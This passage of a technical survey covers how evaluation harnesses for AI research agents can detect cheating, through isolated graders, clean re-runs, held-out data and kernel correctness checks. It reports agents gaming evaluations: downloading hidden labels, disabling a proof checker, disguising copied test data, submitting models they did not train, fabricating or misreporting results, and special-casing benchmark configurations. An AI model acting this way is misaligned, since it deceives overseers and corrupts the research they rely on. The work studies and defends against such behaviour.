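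Package registries are still a gap in both Cursor's policy and Fu and colleagues' policy. Poolside caught agents trying to download other releases of the package they were supposed to repair, and a later release may contain the fix. A private mirror holding only releases from before the fix would prevent this, but it would also be another service to secure. OpenAI's agents exploited a package mirror in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident.

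How much a network block helps depends on where the tasks come from. Zheng and colleagues estimated that it would have protected only about 2% of the exposed tasks in their collection, because most exploits were local. In one exception, a task about matching telecom records, the agent found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden labels and converted them to the required format. The grader was isolated and worked as designed, but it could not detect from the submitted file that the labels had been downloaded.

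### Telling agents not to cheat

An easier option is to leave the access in place and tell the agent not to abuse it. Poolside added one sentence to its task prompts and saw less cheating, but still some. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues ran a much larger test at the security company Dreadnode, which published it in July 2026 as *Every Model Cheats*. They gave 22 models 23 security puzzles each. To solve a puzzle, the agent had to exploit a flaw in a system and recover a hidden string. The puzzles came from public competitions, and the agents had web search.

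Each model worked under three conditions. The first had no instruction about cheating. The second had a standard instruction to solve the task legitimately, without searching for the answer or reading it from the infrastructure. The third had a severe instruction, with a detailed list of prohibited actions and a warning that any of them meant automatic failure. Models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks with no instruction, 18.6% with the standard one and 8.5% with the severe one.

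Total passes fell from 210 in the first condition to 185 in the severe one, but passes without cheating rose from 132 to 174. Models could evidently solve some of the puzzles whose answers they had been looking up, which fits Cursor's results.

Even so, eight models passed at least once by cheating under the severe instruction, and the remaining cheating shifted from web search towards probing the infrastructure. Gemini 3 Flash's cheating rate rose from 30.4% to 69.6% of tasks with the standard instruction, but fell to zero with the severe one. Each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition, so such swings in a single model may be partly chance. The severe instruction also names nearly the same actions that the researchers' detection looked for, so a model that switched to an unlisted exploit could have escaped notice.

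Under the severe instruction, 11 of 506 attempts (2.2%) were cheated passes. At that rate, a search that makes 100 independent attempts has an 89% chance of producing at least one. An instruction is still worth adding because it takes almost no effort and, as Adams and colleagues argue, makes it fair to penalise an agent that ignores it. But the evidence doesn't support using an instruction in place of separation, and Kouremetis and colleagues don't recommend that either.

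### The grader still has to run the agent's code

A harness can have both separations and still accept false work, because the grader has to process the submission. Zheng and colleagues describe a theorem-proving task with an isolated grader. The agent's source code turned off part of the proof checker, and the grader rebuilt the project from that source and accepted an invalid proof. The grader should have controlled that setting itself instead of taking it from the submission. They also repeatedly found graders that load the agent's output from a file format that can run code, which is the same risk as with saved model weights.

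The three imitations that passed SplitBench exploited the need to load the submission before testing it. Once loaded, the code runs inside the adapter's process and can supply the expected values by other means. One task asked the agent to add statistical functions to a library, and the submission passed the calls to another library that already had them. An oracle that checks only the output can't distinguish this from a real implementation. Keeping the adapter secret would make such imitations harder to write, but only stricter tests can reject them.

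Speed is harder to judge than correctness. SplitBench could not convert four tasks that had speed targets, because the submission controls everything in the environment where it runs. A trusted program outside that environment can compare an output with the right answer, but it cannot recompute how long the code took.

Isolation can also fail. Fu and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of their tasks, an agent gained the ability to run code on the grading machine through a flaw in the environment. Virtual machines generally isolate code more strongly than containers, so using them would lower this risk. They would not have stopped the SWE-bench exploit, because that harness runs the submission in the same environment as its tests and the exploit works without escaping it.

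## Re-running claimed results in a clean environment

A harness can protect its grader and answers and still record a result that nobody can reproduce. The agent may have copied the number from a log it wrote itself, or reported the luckiest of many runs. Independent re-execution means running the submission again in a clean environment the agent never touched, to check whether the claimed result recurs.

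### The procedure

Suppose an agent claims that its training script raises a model's accuracy by one point. The harness can check this in five steps:

1. Take only the declared submission, along with the exact claim: which command to run, which metric to read and what number to expect.
2. Build a fresh environment from pinned dependencies, meaning one exact version of every library.
3. Choose new random seeds, the numbers that settle a run's random choices, such as its starting weights.
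4. Run the command several times with the harness's own timer and logger.
5. Compare the results with the claim under a tolerance fixed before the first rerun.

An invented log has no effect because the harness writes its own. The fresh environment removes leftover state, such as a model from an earlier experiment that the script quietly loads. A timer outside the submission's process keeps altered clocks from affecting the measured time. New seeds expose a lucky run, but the harness should draw them after the agent has submitted and check that the script doesn't override them. Fixing the tolerance early stops a reviewer from widening it to save a result they like.

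Re-running a submission can't catch an exploit that works on every run. For example, the program that scheduled 3 of 300 database transactions would get the same winning score on any clean machine.

### Three depths of re-execution

A harness can repeat more or less of the agent's work. Each deeper check also catches most of what the shallower ones do.

| Depth | What the harness runs | What it adds | What still gets past it | Cost |
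| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-scoring | The saved model, with clean grading code | Catches invented scores and altered evaluations | Lucky training runs, forbidden training data, models the agent didn't train | One evaluation |
| Retraining | The submitted training code, with new seeds | Catches lucky seeds, leftover state and weights the code cannot produce | Exploits written into the code, such as training on test data | One training run per seed |
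| Re-implementation | New code written from the method's description | Catches bugs and undisclosed steps in the agent's code | Flaws in the data or benchmark that the new code shares | Skilled work, plus the training runs |

A mismatch between the claimed and re-run results does not prove cheating, however deep the re-run goes. Atinafu and Cohen counted a mismatch as a compromise only if the evaluation script had changed or the file logs showed access to test data. They recorded the rest as inconclusive.

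### Re-scoring in PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) combines re-scoring with a review of the agent's code. Each agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark such as school mathematics or function calling, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. The agent submits a trained model that must run with the packages installed at the start, and the organisers score it themselves. A judge agent then reads the code from the run to decide whether the training used test data and whether the submitted model descends from the permitted base model. A flagged run gets the score of the untrained base model.

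The judge matters because re-scoring with clean grading code would have accepted most of the violations and given the models the same high scores again. The judge raised 23 contamination flags among newly evaluated agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer overall, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, and in one case it had renamed functions to disguise copied test problems. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, gave up on its own failed training and submitted a published instruction-tuned model.

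Retraining would have caught only some of this. Kimi's code could not have produced the weights Kimi submitted in an environment that contained only the base model. But a script with test questions in its training data would train on them again. In one run, Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the test, so even a faithful re-implementation could repeat the contamination.

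The grader also loads whatever settings come with a model. Gemini 3 Pro changed its model's configuration so that the evaluation script would use a different prompt template from the intended one. It disclosed the change in its final message, but another agent might not have.

The paper doesn't describe retraining any models from the agents' code. It puts the GPU cost at up to about $30 for each pairing of model and benchmark, so retraining all 28 of one agent's submissions five times each would cost at most about $4,200. The actual cost should be lower, because the ten hours include the agent's failed experiments.

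Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents three times on each pairing, but each run repeated the whole research process. Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9% on function calling, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points. Such repeats help compare agents, but they don't show whether a particular training script would give the same result twice. The flag counts are also from early 2026. *TrainExplorer* (2026) has since tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, under the same protocol, and they may behave differently.

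### Why the best of 100 attempts looks too good

PostTrainBench lets agents query the target benchmark while they work, so an agent can try many versions and keep the one that scores highest. Re-scoring the same weights on the same questions mostly reproduces any luck in that version's score.

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes to a training script and none of them has any effect. Accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation σ of 0.3 points, following a normal distribution. The best of the 100 will then show an expected gain of

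E[max] ≈ 2.51σ = 2.51 × 0.3 ≈ 0.75 points.

Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse. It grows slowly with the number of attempts, from 0.46 points for 10 attempts to about 1.16 for 10,000.

Five fresh runs of the winner remove the inflation, since nobody selected them for their scores. Their average has a standard error of

0.3/√5 ≈ 0.13 points,

so it will usually land within about 0.26 points of the true gain, which is zero. This assumes that the harness already knows the baseline's accuracy precisely. If it measures the baseline with five runs as well, the standard error of the difference rises to about 0.19.

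The inflation can easily return. Averaging the original winning run with the five new ones would restore about 0.13 points of false gain. Rerunning five finalists that offer no real improvement five times each and keeping the best average would restore about 0.16 points.

The winner's curse also affects the choice of tolerance. If all 100 changes truly helped by 0.5 points, the best would appear to help by 1.25, and its reruns would fall well short of that, so a harness that required the claimed number to recur would reject a real improvement. It is better to test whether the fresh average beats the baseline by a margin fixed beforehand, and then record the fresh average as the score. With five runs and a known baseline, a gain of about 0.31 points would rule out chance at the 1% level.

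*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case study called InnovationEval, in which agents made many near-identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the study removed the selection that its rules did not allow.

### How the NanoGPT speedrun accepts records

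The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, started by the researcher Keller Jordan, to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 or lower as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. According to the contest's documentation, *modded nanogpt*, a new record must leave the streams of training and validation data unchanged. It must also come with enough run logs to show, at *p* < 0.01, that its mean loss is at most 3.28, so one lucky run is not enough.

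A submission from May 2026 shows how the test works. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes a small change to the model's attention layers that allowed 30 fewer training steps. Ten runs on H200 GPUs had a mean loss of 3.27865 and a standard deviation of 0.00105, which gives

*t* = (3.28 − 3.27865)/(0.00105/√10) ≈ 4.07,

or *p* ≈ 0.0014. Cutting the same 30 steps without the new attention layers saved even more time, but the mean loss rose to 3.28316 and missed the target.

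The record this submission set out to beat had beaten the target by a much smaller margin. In ten runs on the same machine, its mean loss was 3.27941 with a standard deviation of 0.00145. With that spread, about a third of single runs would miss the target, and the ten runs together give only *p* ≈ 0.11. A record that has already passed can therefore fail the same test when someone repeats it, particularly on different hardware. Such failures are likely because contestants have good reason to stop just below the target.

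Times depend even more on the machine. The old record took about 81.8 seconds officially but 85.9 seconds on H100s that djdumpling's team rented from another provider. That gap is about seven times the 0.6 seconds the new submission claimed to save. The team timed both versions on each machine and found savings of 0.55 and 0.69 seconds, which is much better evidence than comparing against the official time. Jordan validates records on machines from one company, Prime Intellect.

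Pinning software versions helps only partly. A later version of *modded nanogpt* offers a container that fixes the versions of Python and the main GPU libraries, but the GPU driver still comes from the host machine. The timing rules also affect the result. When they changed in early 2025, the organisers re-timed record 21, and its time rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes.

Agents now compete in the speedrun. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by Codex and Claude Code on a track that counts training steps instead of seconds. With that many attempts, the winner's curse is a serious risk, and the track's rules require results to exceed a statistical noise floor. One of Claude's candidates was based on 31 runs and one of Codex's on 8.

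The agents ran these repeats themselves, so the repeats filter out bad candidates but don't provide an independent check. The agents' summaries were also unreliable. A monitoring agent overlooked a run that Codex hadn't committed to the repository, so it reported Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex already had one at 2,949. Claude also claimed that Codex had run no repeats with new seeds during one phase, because it missed them due to how Codex named its files. To avoid such errors, a harness should count runs from the raw logs.

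OpenAI went further in Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes. Most entrants used coding agents. *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that OpenAI independently reproduced every submission on the record leaderboard. The rules in *record submissions* require an entry to beat the current leader by at least 0.005 nats (a unit of loss), again at *p* < 0.01. The fixed margin excludes tiny gains that enough runs could make statistically significant. One entry, *Record* (2026), lists a mean of 1.08563 bits per byte over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0007.

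Retraining was practical because the rules capped training and evaluation at ten minutes each on eight GPUs, or at most 2.7 GPU-hours per repeat. But there were more than 2,000 submissions, and OpenAI needed an automated reviewer to decide which ones people should look at. At that scale, organizers also have to budget which results they re-run. OpenAI doesn't report how many submissions failed to reproduce, which would have been one of the most useful results of the contest.

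### Rebuilding a method from its description

Re-implementation is the only one of the three checks that doesn't rely on the agent's code, but its failures are hard to interpret. *RECLAIM* (2026) cites an effort that, even with papers written by people, reproduced only 162 of 255 without using the authors' code. The results in the other 36% may still be correct, since many papers leave out details a second team would need.

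Using agents to re-run results is cheaper but adds another source of error. *RECLAIM* finds that agents reproduce considerably fewer results when no code is available. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents rebuilt social-science analyses without the original code. For the strongest, just over 40% of the coefficients they produced matched the originals exactly after rounding. The best agent and the one that did worst on most measures both ran on GPT-5.4, but the software around the model differed. A reproduction may therefore fail because of the checker's tools rather than a problem with the claim.

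Older results are lower still. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best agent of early 2025 scored 21% on PaperBench, a test of replicating machine-learning papers from scratch. On a subset of the papers, it scored 27% against 41% for a human baseline. These models are well out of date, but the human score suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the task itself. A failed re-implementation is therefore mostly a reason to look more closely at the method, though a successful one is strong evidence for it.

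### How many agent results survive

Nobody appears to have published a study that re-ran a large set of agent-produced research results and counted how many could be reproduced. The nearest evidence comes from audits of agents' records. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems. A language model judged the integrity of every submission, and only 21 of 135 passed.

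The judge that produced that 16% compared each paper with the agent's files and did not repeat the experiments, so the figure is not the share of results that would survive a re-run. The figure also depends on the choice of judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-graded 30 submissions with a different model and different software, twice as many passed.

They also used human labels for 256 numerical claims to find out what was wrong with the numbers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for the reported value would have accepted 87–95% of them. A submission should therefore state which command produces each number. Otherwise, the harness could re-run the wrong experiment and confirm a figure that doesn't support the claim.

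However, failing to trace a number proves little. The team's automatic checker was right about 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but human annotators could trace most of the claims it did not certify.

Two smaller findings also suggest that agents' own reports of success deserve little trust. MLR-Bench, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise it, found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases it inspected. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment called EviBound, in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks and none passed verification, though eight tasks are far too few to give a general rate. The agent's claims matched the verified results only when the system itself required evidence before accepting a claim.

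Any future survival rate for agents' results will need to be compared with the rate for human research. The same survey cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies centred on language models. Of the studies whose code ran, none reproduced in full.

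## Scoring on held-out data and limiting its reuse

If an agent has fitted its work to the test data, re-running the submission on the same data gives the same flattering score. To find out whether the result holds elsewhere, the harness has to score it on something the agent did not use. It can hold back several things:

- test items, such as questions or labelled images, to catch work fitted to particular examples;
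- input shapes, meaning the sizes and other parameters a program must handle, to catch code that is fast or correct only in the cases the harness times;
- random seeds, which produce new inputs from the same generator, to catch stored outputs;
- whole tasks or benchmarks, to catch methods that work only in the setting where the agent developed them.

An agent can learn about data it never sees from the scores it gets back, so hiding the data is not enough. For example, competitors on the competition platform Kaggle receive test items without labels and submit predictions for all of them. Kaggle scores one part of the set after every submission and posts the result on a public leaderboard, but it reveals the scores on the other, private part only when the competition ends. Competitors get feedback on the public part each time they submit, so only the private part provides held-out verification.

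### How repeated scoring wears out hidden data

Suppose a harness measures accuracy on *n* hidden items drawn at random. If someone fixes *k* models before seeing any score, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any measured accuracy is wrong by more than ε to

2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*).

Setting this equal to a permitted failure rate δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2*k*/δ)/(2*n*)).

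With 10,000 items, 1,000 models and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 2.3 points. Because *k* is inside a logarithm, a million models would raise this bound only to 3.0 points.

The calculation fails once the agent reads its scores, because each new model then depends on the hidden items through the earlier answers. Suppose the harness returns a single bit per attempt, such as whether the new version beat the old one. After *k* attempts there are 2ᵏ possible histories, and the agent might submit a different model after each. The bound has to cover all of those models, so a term proportional to *k* replaces the logarithm and the error can grow like √(*k*/*n*). For the same numbers,

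√(1,000/10,000) ≈ 0.32, or 32 points.

This figure leaves out constant factors and describes a worst case. With the constants included, the bound for one-bit answers is about 19 points.

Blum and Hardt (2015) prove in *The Ladder* that a simple attack reaches this growth rate. The attacker submits lists of random labels, keeps those that happen to score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. With 1,000 lists and 10,000 items whose true labels are coin flips, the combined list should score about 57%, although its accuracy on new data would still be 50%.

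Ordinary analysis can do similar damage. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who looks for useful variables in a training set, checks each one on a holdout set and builds a classifier from those that pass. The labels were random, and both sets had 10,000 examples. With 500 variables, the classifier's accuracy on the reused holdout set was over 63%. The analyst had adapted to the holdout only once, when using the results for individual variables to build the classifier.

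### The Ladder

A harness can slow this wear by returning less information. Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, does so in four steps:

1. The harness chooses a step size η and stores the best error rate so far.
2. It computes the new submission's error rate on the hidden items.
3. If the new rate beats the stored one by more than η, the harness rounds it to the nearest multiple of η, then stores and returns it.
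4. Otherwise, it returns the stored rate again.

With a step of one point and a stored error rate of 20%, submissions at 19.4% and 35% both get back 20%, while one at 18.7% gets back 19%. The agent therefore never learns the score of an unsuccessful attempt.

The stored rate can improve only about 1/η times, so the harness gives away roughly (1/η) log(*k*/η) bits in total, instead of an amount proportional to *k*. A smaller step shows finer improvements but leaks more. With the step that balances the two, the error of the best score is at most of the order of

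(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3).

For 10,000 items and 1,000 attempts, this error bound is about 12 points, again without constants. That is still loose, but 100,000 attempts would raise it only to 13 points, while √(*k*/*n*) would exceed 100%. The guarantee covers only the best score so far. Blum and Hardt accepted this limit because, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can accurately score many more than *n*² adaptively chosen submissions.

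The Ladder also has a version that sets the step automatically, from the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the stored best. In the paper's test on 4,000 random labels, the majority-vote attack badly inflated scores under Kaggle's rules but only slightly under the Ladder. The Ladder also did little harm to honest competitors. Across 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, it produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle, with no statistically significant differences.

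Parallel agents weaken the protection if each has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the hidden data needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If agents share their findings, it would be better to run one Ladder for the whole group.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, reveals a holdout score only when the agent appears to have overfitted. The agent has full access to a training set and sends each model it wants to check to the harness, which keeps the holdout set:

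1. The harness scores the model on both sets.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 4 points, to which it has added random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training score, which the agent could have computed itself.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout score with noise added and takes one unit from a budget *B*.
5. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

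A successful check thus reveals only that the two scores roughly agree. The noise keeps any single holdout item from having much effect on the answers, an idea borrowed from differential privacy. To keep *m* answers within τ of the truth, with a failure probability of at most β, the holdout set needs a number of items of the order of

(ln(*m*/β)/τ²) · min{*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ))}.

The agent can therefore make a very large number of checks as long as few of them detect overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false gain, although its answers could be off by up to the 4-point threshold.

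The formal guarantee requires too much data to be practical. With the constants in the proof, keeping 1,000 answers within 10 points at 95% confidence would take about 1.7 million holdout items, even with a budget of one. The experiment worked with much looser settings than the proof requires, but it tested only one fairly mild kind of adaptation. A model that has memorised its training data would show a large gap between training and holdout scores at every check and soon exhaust the budget. Using a visible validation set in place of the training set would help.

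### Why Kaggle competitors overfitted so little

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions and found little overfitting from reuse. Among the competitions scored on accuracy, the one with the most entries had 35,247 submissions (*k*) and a public set of 249,344 items (*n*). Its public and private accuracy were almost equal, although the worst-case rate √(*k*/*n*) would allow an error of 38 percentage points.

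The best submissions had the most opportunity to overfit, so the team examined the top 10% separately. In two of the four largest accuracy competitions, the public and private scores differed by about one percentage point, and in one of those the private score was higher. Most of the competitions with larger gaps had obvious flaws, such as a public set of only 90 items or data from just seven people. Statistical tests found more gaps than chance alone would produce, especially among the top submissions, but these were usually below one percentage point.

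One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that people who use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the last one are effectively following the Ladder already. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) instead credits the similarity of competing models, because *k* models that make mostly the same mistakes amount to far fewer than *k* independent attempts. Similarity might also limit overfitting by agents, since versions of one program often differ only slightly.

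Automation alone doesn't seem to make overfitting inevitable either. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found none in about 60% of automated searches for model settings. But research agents differ from Kaggle competitors in ways that matter more than automation. A Kaggle submission is a list of predictions, which can't change during scoring, whereas an agent often submits a program that can inspect its inputs and change its behavior to suit them. Kaggle also limits how often people may submit, while an agent may use hundreds of scores to refine one line of work. And a harness for GPU kernels may have only three test configurations instead of thousands of randomly drawn items.

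The Kaggle result probably carries over to agents that submit predictions on large random test sets, but it offers little reassurance about programs scored on a few known configurations.

### Kernels tuned to the benchmark

Gallego (2026) tested such programs in *Gaming Without an Attacker*. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 optimised GPU kernels for 10 scientific and 12 cryptographic tasks on an Apple M1 Pro chip. In each round, a model rewrote the current kernel, and the harness kept the new version if it scored higher on the test configurations (usually three). The model received the speed and correctness results for each configuration.

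After 10 to 15 rounds, the harness ran the final kernel on one held-out configuration, which had a new size, parameter set or data distribution. The loop never gave the model that score. *Metal-Sci* (2026) had already used this arrangement for the scientific tasks. No prompt asked the models to exploit the benchmark, and the instructions required kernels that also worked for other configurations.

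Of 65 searches, 53 produced a kernel at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting one on the test configurations. Sixteen of these speedups (30%) did not carry over to the held-out configuration.

| Why the win failed | Wins | Example | Test speed-up | Held-out speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code tuned to the test configurations and neglected elsewhere | 9 | Opus 4.7 on a step in a cryptographic proof | 8.14× | 0.90× |
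| Wrong results on a path the search never ran | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro on a lookup task | 36.5× | Wrong output |
| A strategy fitted to the test data or sizes | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro on sorting values into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| No room for improvement on the held-out configuration | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro on a number transform | 1.40× | 1.01× |

In the cryptographic-proof example, every test configuration used polynomials of degree 2. Opus wrote a fast path for that degree, which it called "the benchmark case" in its response, and left a slow general path for other degrees. The instructions prohibited hardcoding configuration values. The kernel complied because it read the degree at run time and then checked whether it was 2.

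A reviewer could find that check by searching the code, but some failures involved no such check. In another task, Opus rewrote a shared subroutine in a way that suited the test mode. The held-out mode used the subroutine five times as often, which overloaded the processor's registers, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times its original speed. Opus had not mentioned the held-out mode in any of its ten rounds of reasoning. Eight of the nine kernels in the table's top row gave correct results on the held-out configuration but ran slower than the starting kernel, so a held-out test has to measure speed as well as correctness.

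The 30% figure is not a rate of cheating. *SpecBench* (2026) labels an optimisation as reward hacking when it improves the public metric but not the private one. By that rule all sixteen would count, including the two kernels that had reached the limits of the hardware. Gallego's figure also leaves out some exploits. The instructions for three tasks had revealed the held-out configuration by mistake, and four winning kernels passed with code written specifically for it.

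To test the effect of this leak, Gallego repeated the three tasks with all three models, once with the disclosure and once without it. Removing the disclosure eliminated all four cases of code prompted by it. The number of passes barely changed, from seven of nine to eight of nine, but the held-out speed-up of one of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 2.31× to 0.68×.

Keeping the configuration secret doesn't help if a model can guess it. Cryptographic standards use only a few moduli, so a kernel can have a special path for each. A size drawn at random from 100,000 possibilities is much safer. Gallego proves that code which recognises *L* particular configurations can inflate its average score by at most

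2σ*L*√(μ/*N*),

where *N* is the number of test configurations, drawn at random, μ the probability of the likeliest one, and σ the largest amount by which recognising a configuration can shift the score. The bound does not cover strategies fitted to general properties of the data, such as how evenly values fall into buckets. Those call for a held-out test with a different distribution.

By the same mathematics, three configurations are far too few to guarantee an accurate score. To certify a score to within a tenth of its range after ten rounds, a harness would need about 530 randomly drawn configurations if it returned one bit per round, and about 67,000 if it returned full-precision scores, as this one did.

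The study ran each combination of task and model only once, on one chip, so the 30% is imprecise. When Gallego repeated three of Opus's searches, one win did not recur. The proof kernel again slowed down on the held-out degree, to 0.89 times its original speed, but for a different reason. The classification of failures also depends partly on judgement. A language model assigned the categories, and a second one, working blind, agreed on 15 of 21 cases.

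### Final tests the agents never optimised

Holding out whole benchmarks can show whether a method works beyond the tests that guided it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this in an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in smaller models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours.

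The study divided its evaluations by purpose:

- Three to five benchmarks per problem guided the agents. They knew the names and scores of these benchmarks but never saw the test examples.
- Another benchmark stayed hidden. The agents' instructions did not mention it, and the operating system kept its data out of their reach.
- Petri, a tool that audits a model's behaviour in simulated conversations, provided the final test, along with trials on larger models.

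An agent submitted code that trained a model. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data, and a separate evaluator then scored the resulting weights. The guiding score was the geometric mean of the improvements on the separate benchmarks, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. Requiring improvement on every benchmark mattered because optimising a single one did not produce improvements that generalised.

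For all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further. Because this selection could inflate the chosen methods' scores, they treat the benchmark as validation data. They did not use the Petri results for selection, and on Petri the chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison. In a later experiment, agents optimised Petri scores directly, so Petri could not serve as an independent test there.

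Agents can overfit a benchmark without seeing its test examples if they receive a score after every attempt. Chen and colleagues argue that hiding the examples prevents overfitting, but their agents received such scores for each guiding benchmark, and the researchers themselves say that the best of roughly 150 scored methods will look better than it is. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which was one of the main forms of cheating in the 2.4% of 1,601 runs that the team excluded. A Ladder with a step larger than the scorer's noise would make such resubmissions mostly pointless.

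*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) similarly uses one score to guide an agent's work and another to select agents when a search rewrites the agents themselves. On 38 kernel-task settings outside the selection benchmark, the exploit rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for a later one. The measurements do not show which changes caused the drop.

### What hidden data costs

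Hidden data gives an agent less to learn from. One of Gallego's incorrect kernels had a constant that was wrong by 5 parts in 2³³, and an agent might have fixed it if the harness had reported the failure. The Ladder also hides real improvements smaller than its step until enough of them add up. Holding items back makes scores on the remaining items noisier. Splitting 10,000 items in half raises the standard error of an accuracy near 50% from 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

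The other drawback is that data the agents have used up must be replaced. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning the old one into validation data after each round. Ten rounds with 10,000 new items each would take 100,000 labelled items. It is hard to say how often a set needs replacing. Keeping √(*k*/*n*) at or below 5 points with 10,000 items would allow only 25 scores. The Kaggle results suggest that this limit is far too strict for ordinary predictions.

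New input shapes and seeds take much less work, because a program can generate them after the agent submits. AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026) documents a tool that does this for GPU kernels and keeps the generated shapes out of the shared code repository. But someone has to start the tool by hand after each optimisation run, so a kernel can finish a normal run without being tested on a new shape. Whole benchmarks take the most work to replace, since someone has to build and validate each one. A team may prefer to reserve them for final results and have a judge model read the code in the meantime, an alternative that *EvilGenie* compares with held-out tests.

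## Checking that a fast GPU kernel is also correct

Testing a GPU kernel on new shapes helps only if the harness checks each output correctly and times the kernel accurately. Because faster kernels score higher, a kernel that skips the computation and still passes the correctness check will rank near the top.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common operations in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). It released more than 17,000 kernels, so outsiders could check the claim.

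A reader known as @main_horse tested some of the kernels from Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer and found that the system had cheated. Sakana credited this reader in a statement of 22 February, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* page reproduces. Sakana said the system had used a memory exploit in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, began revising its paper and said it had made its evaluation and timing code more robust.

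Sakana had some warning. Halfacree reports that the company had already thrown out early results because the system was reusing output from an earlier PyTorch run. On 14 February, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) had also described removing a result that was "way too fast" from its tests on KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana used. METR believed the kernel had received memory that still held the correct answer from the reference run. Sakana's statement doesn't explain its own flaw in detail, but the flaw was probably of the same type.

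In a follow-up later that year, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the search on 200 KernelBench tasks. In each task, a model gets PyTorch code and must write a faster kernel that does the same thing. The average speed-up was 3.13×, but it fell to 1.49× when the team excluded the tasks it considered compromised, over 40% of the total. In some of these, the outputs were all close to zero or barely changed with the input. In most, a language model had judged that the reference PyTorch code was needlessly slow or had redundant steps.

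A kernel can therefore be correct and still have a meaningless speed-up. One kernel ran 123.6 times as fast as the reference on a task that included a softmax over a single number. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so a single number's share is always 1, and the kernel could fill in that value without reading the input. Another kernel ran 51 times as fast as its reference, which multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix inefficiently. Diagonal multiplication had also been one of the largest gains in Sakana's original announcement, at about 57×. Both kernels would have passed a stricter correctness check, because the fault was in the tasks.

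The team's own benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input shapes and starting weights and measures running time in more than one way. On its tasks, the search sped up forward passes (the computations that turn a model's inputs into outputs) by up to 2.5×. The search still optimised speed at a single input shape, and some kernels lost their advantage at other shapes.

Lange and colleagues also had language models screen kernels before testing them on a GPU, where compiling each one takes at least a minute. For forward passes, this raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. But the screening models were only 73–82% accurate, depending on the type of error, so they can save GPU time but can't replace running the kernel.

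### How a wrong kernel passes

KernelBench's original check runs the kernel and the reference on five random inputs of one fixed shape. It accepts the kernel if every output value *x* is close enough to the corresponding reference value *y*:

|*x* − *y*| ≤ *a* + *r*|*y*|,

where the absolute tolerance *a* and the relative tolerance *r* are both 0.01.

Suppose the task is a softmax over 1,000 roughly equal numbers, so each correct output is about 0.001. A kernel that returns zero everywhere is off by about 0.001, and it passes because the check allows errors slightly more than 0.01. A tolerance of 0.0001 would catch it. But with 16,384 numbers, the correct outputs shrink to about 0.00006, and the same kernel would pass again.

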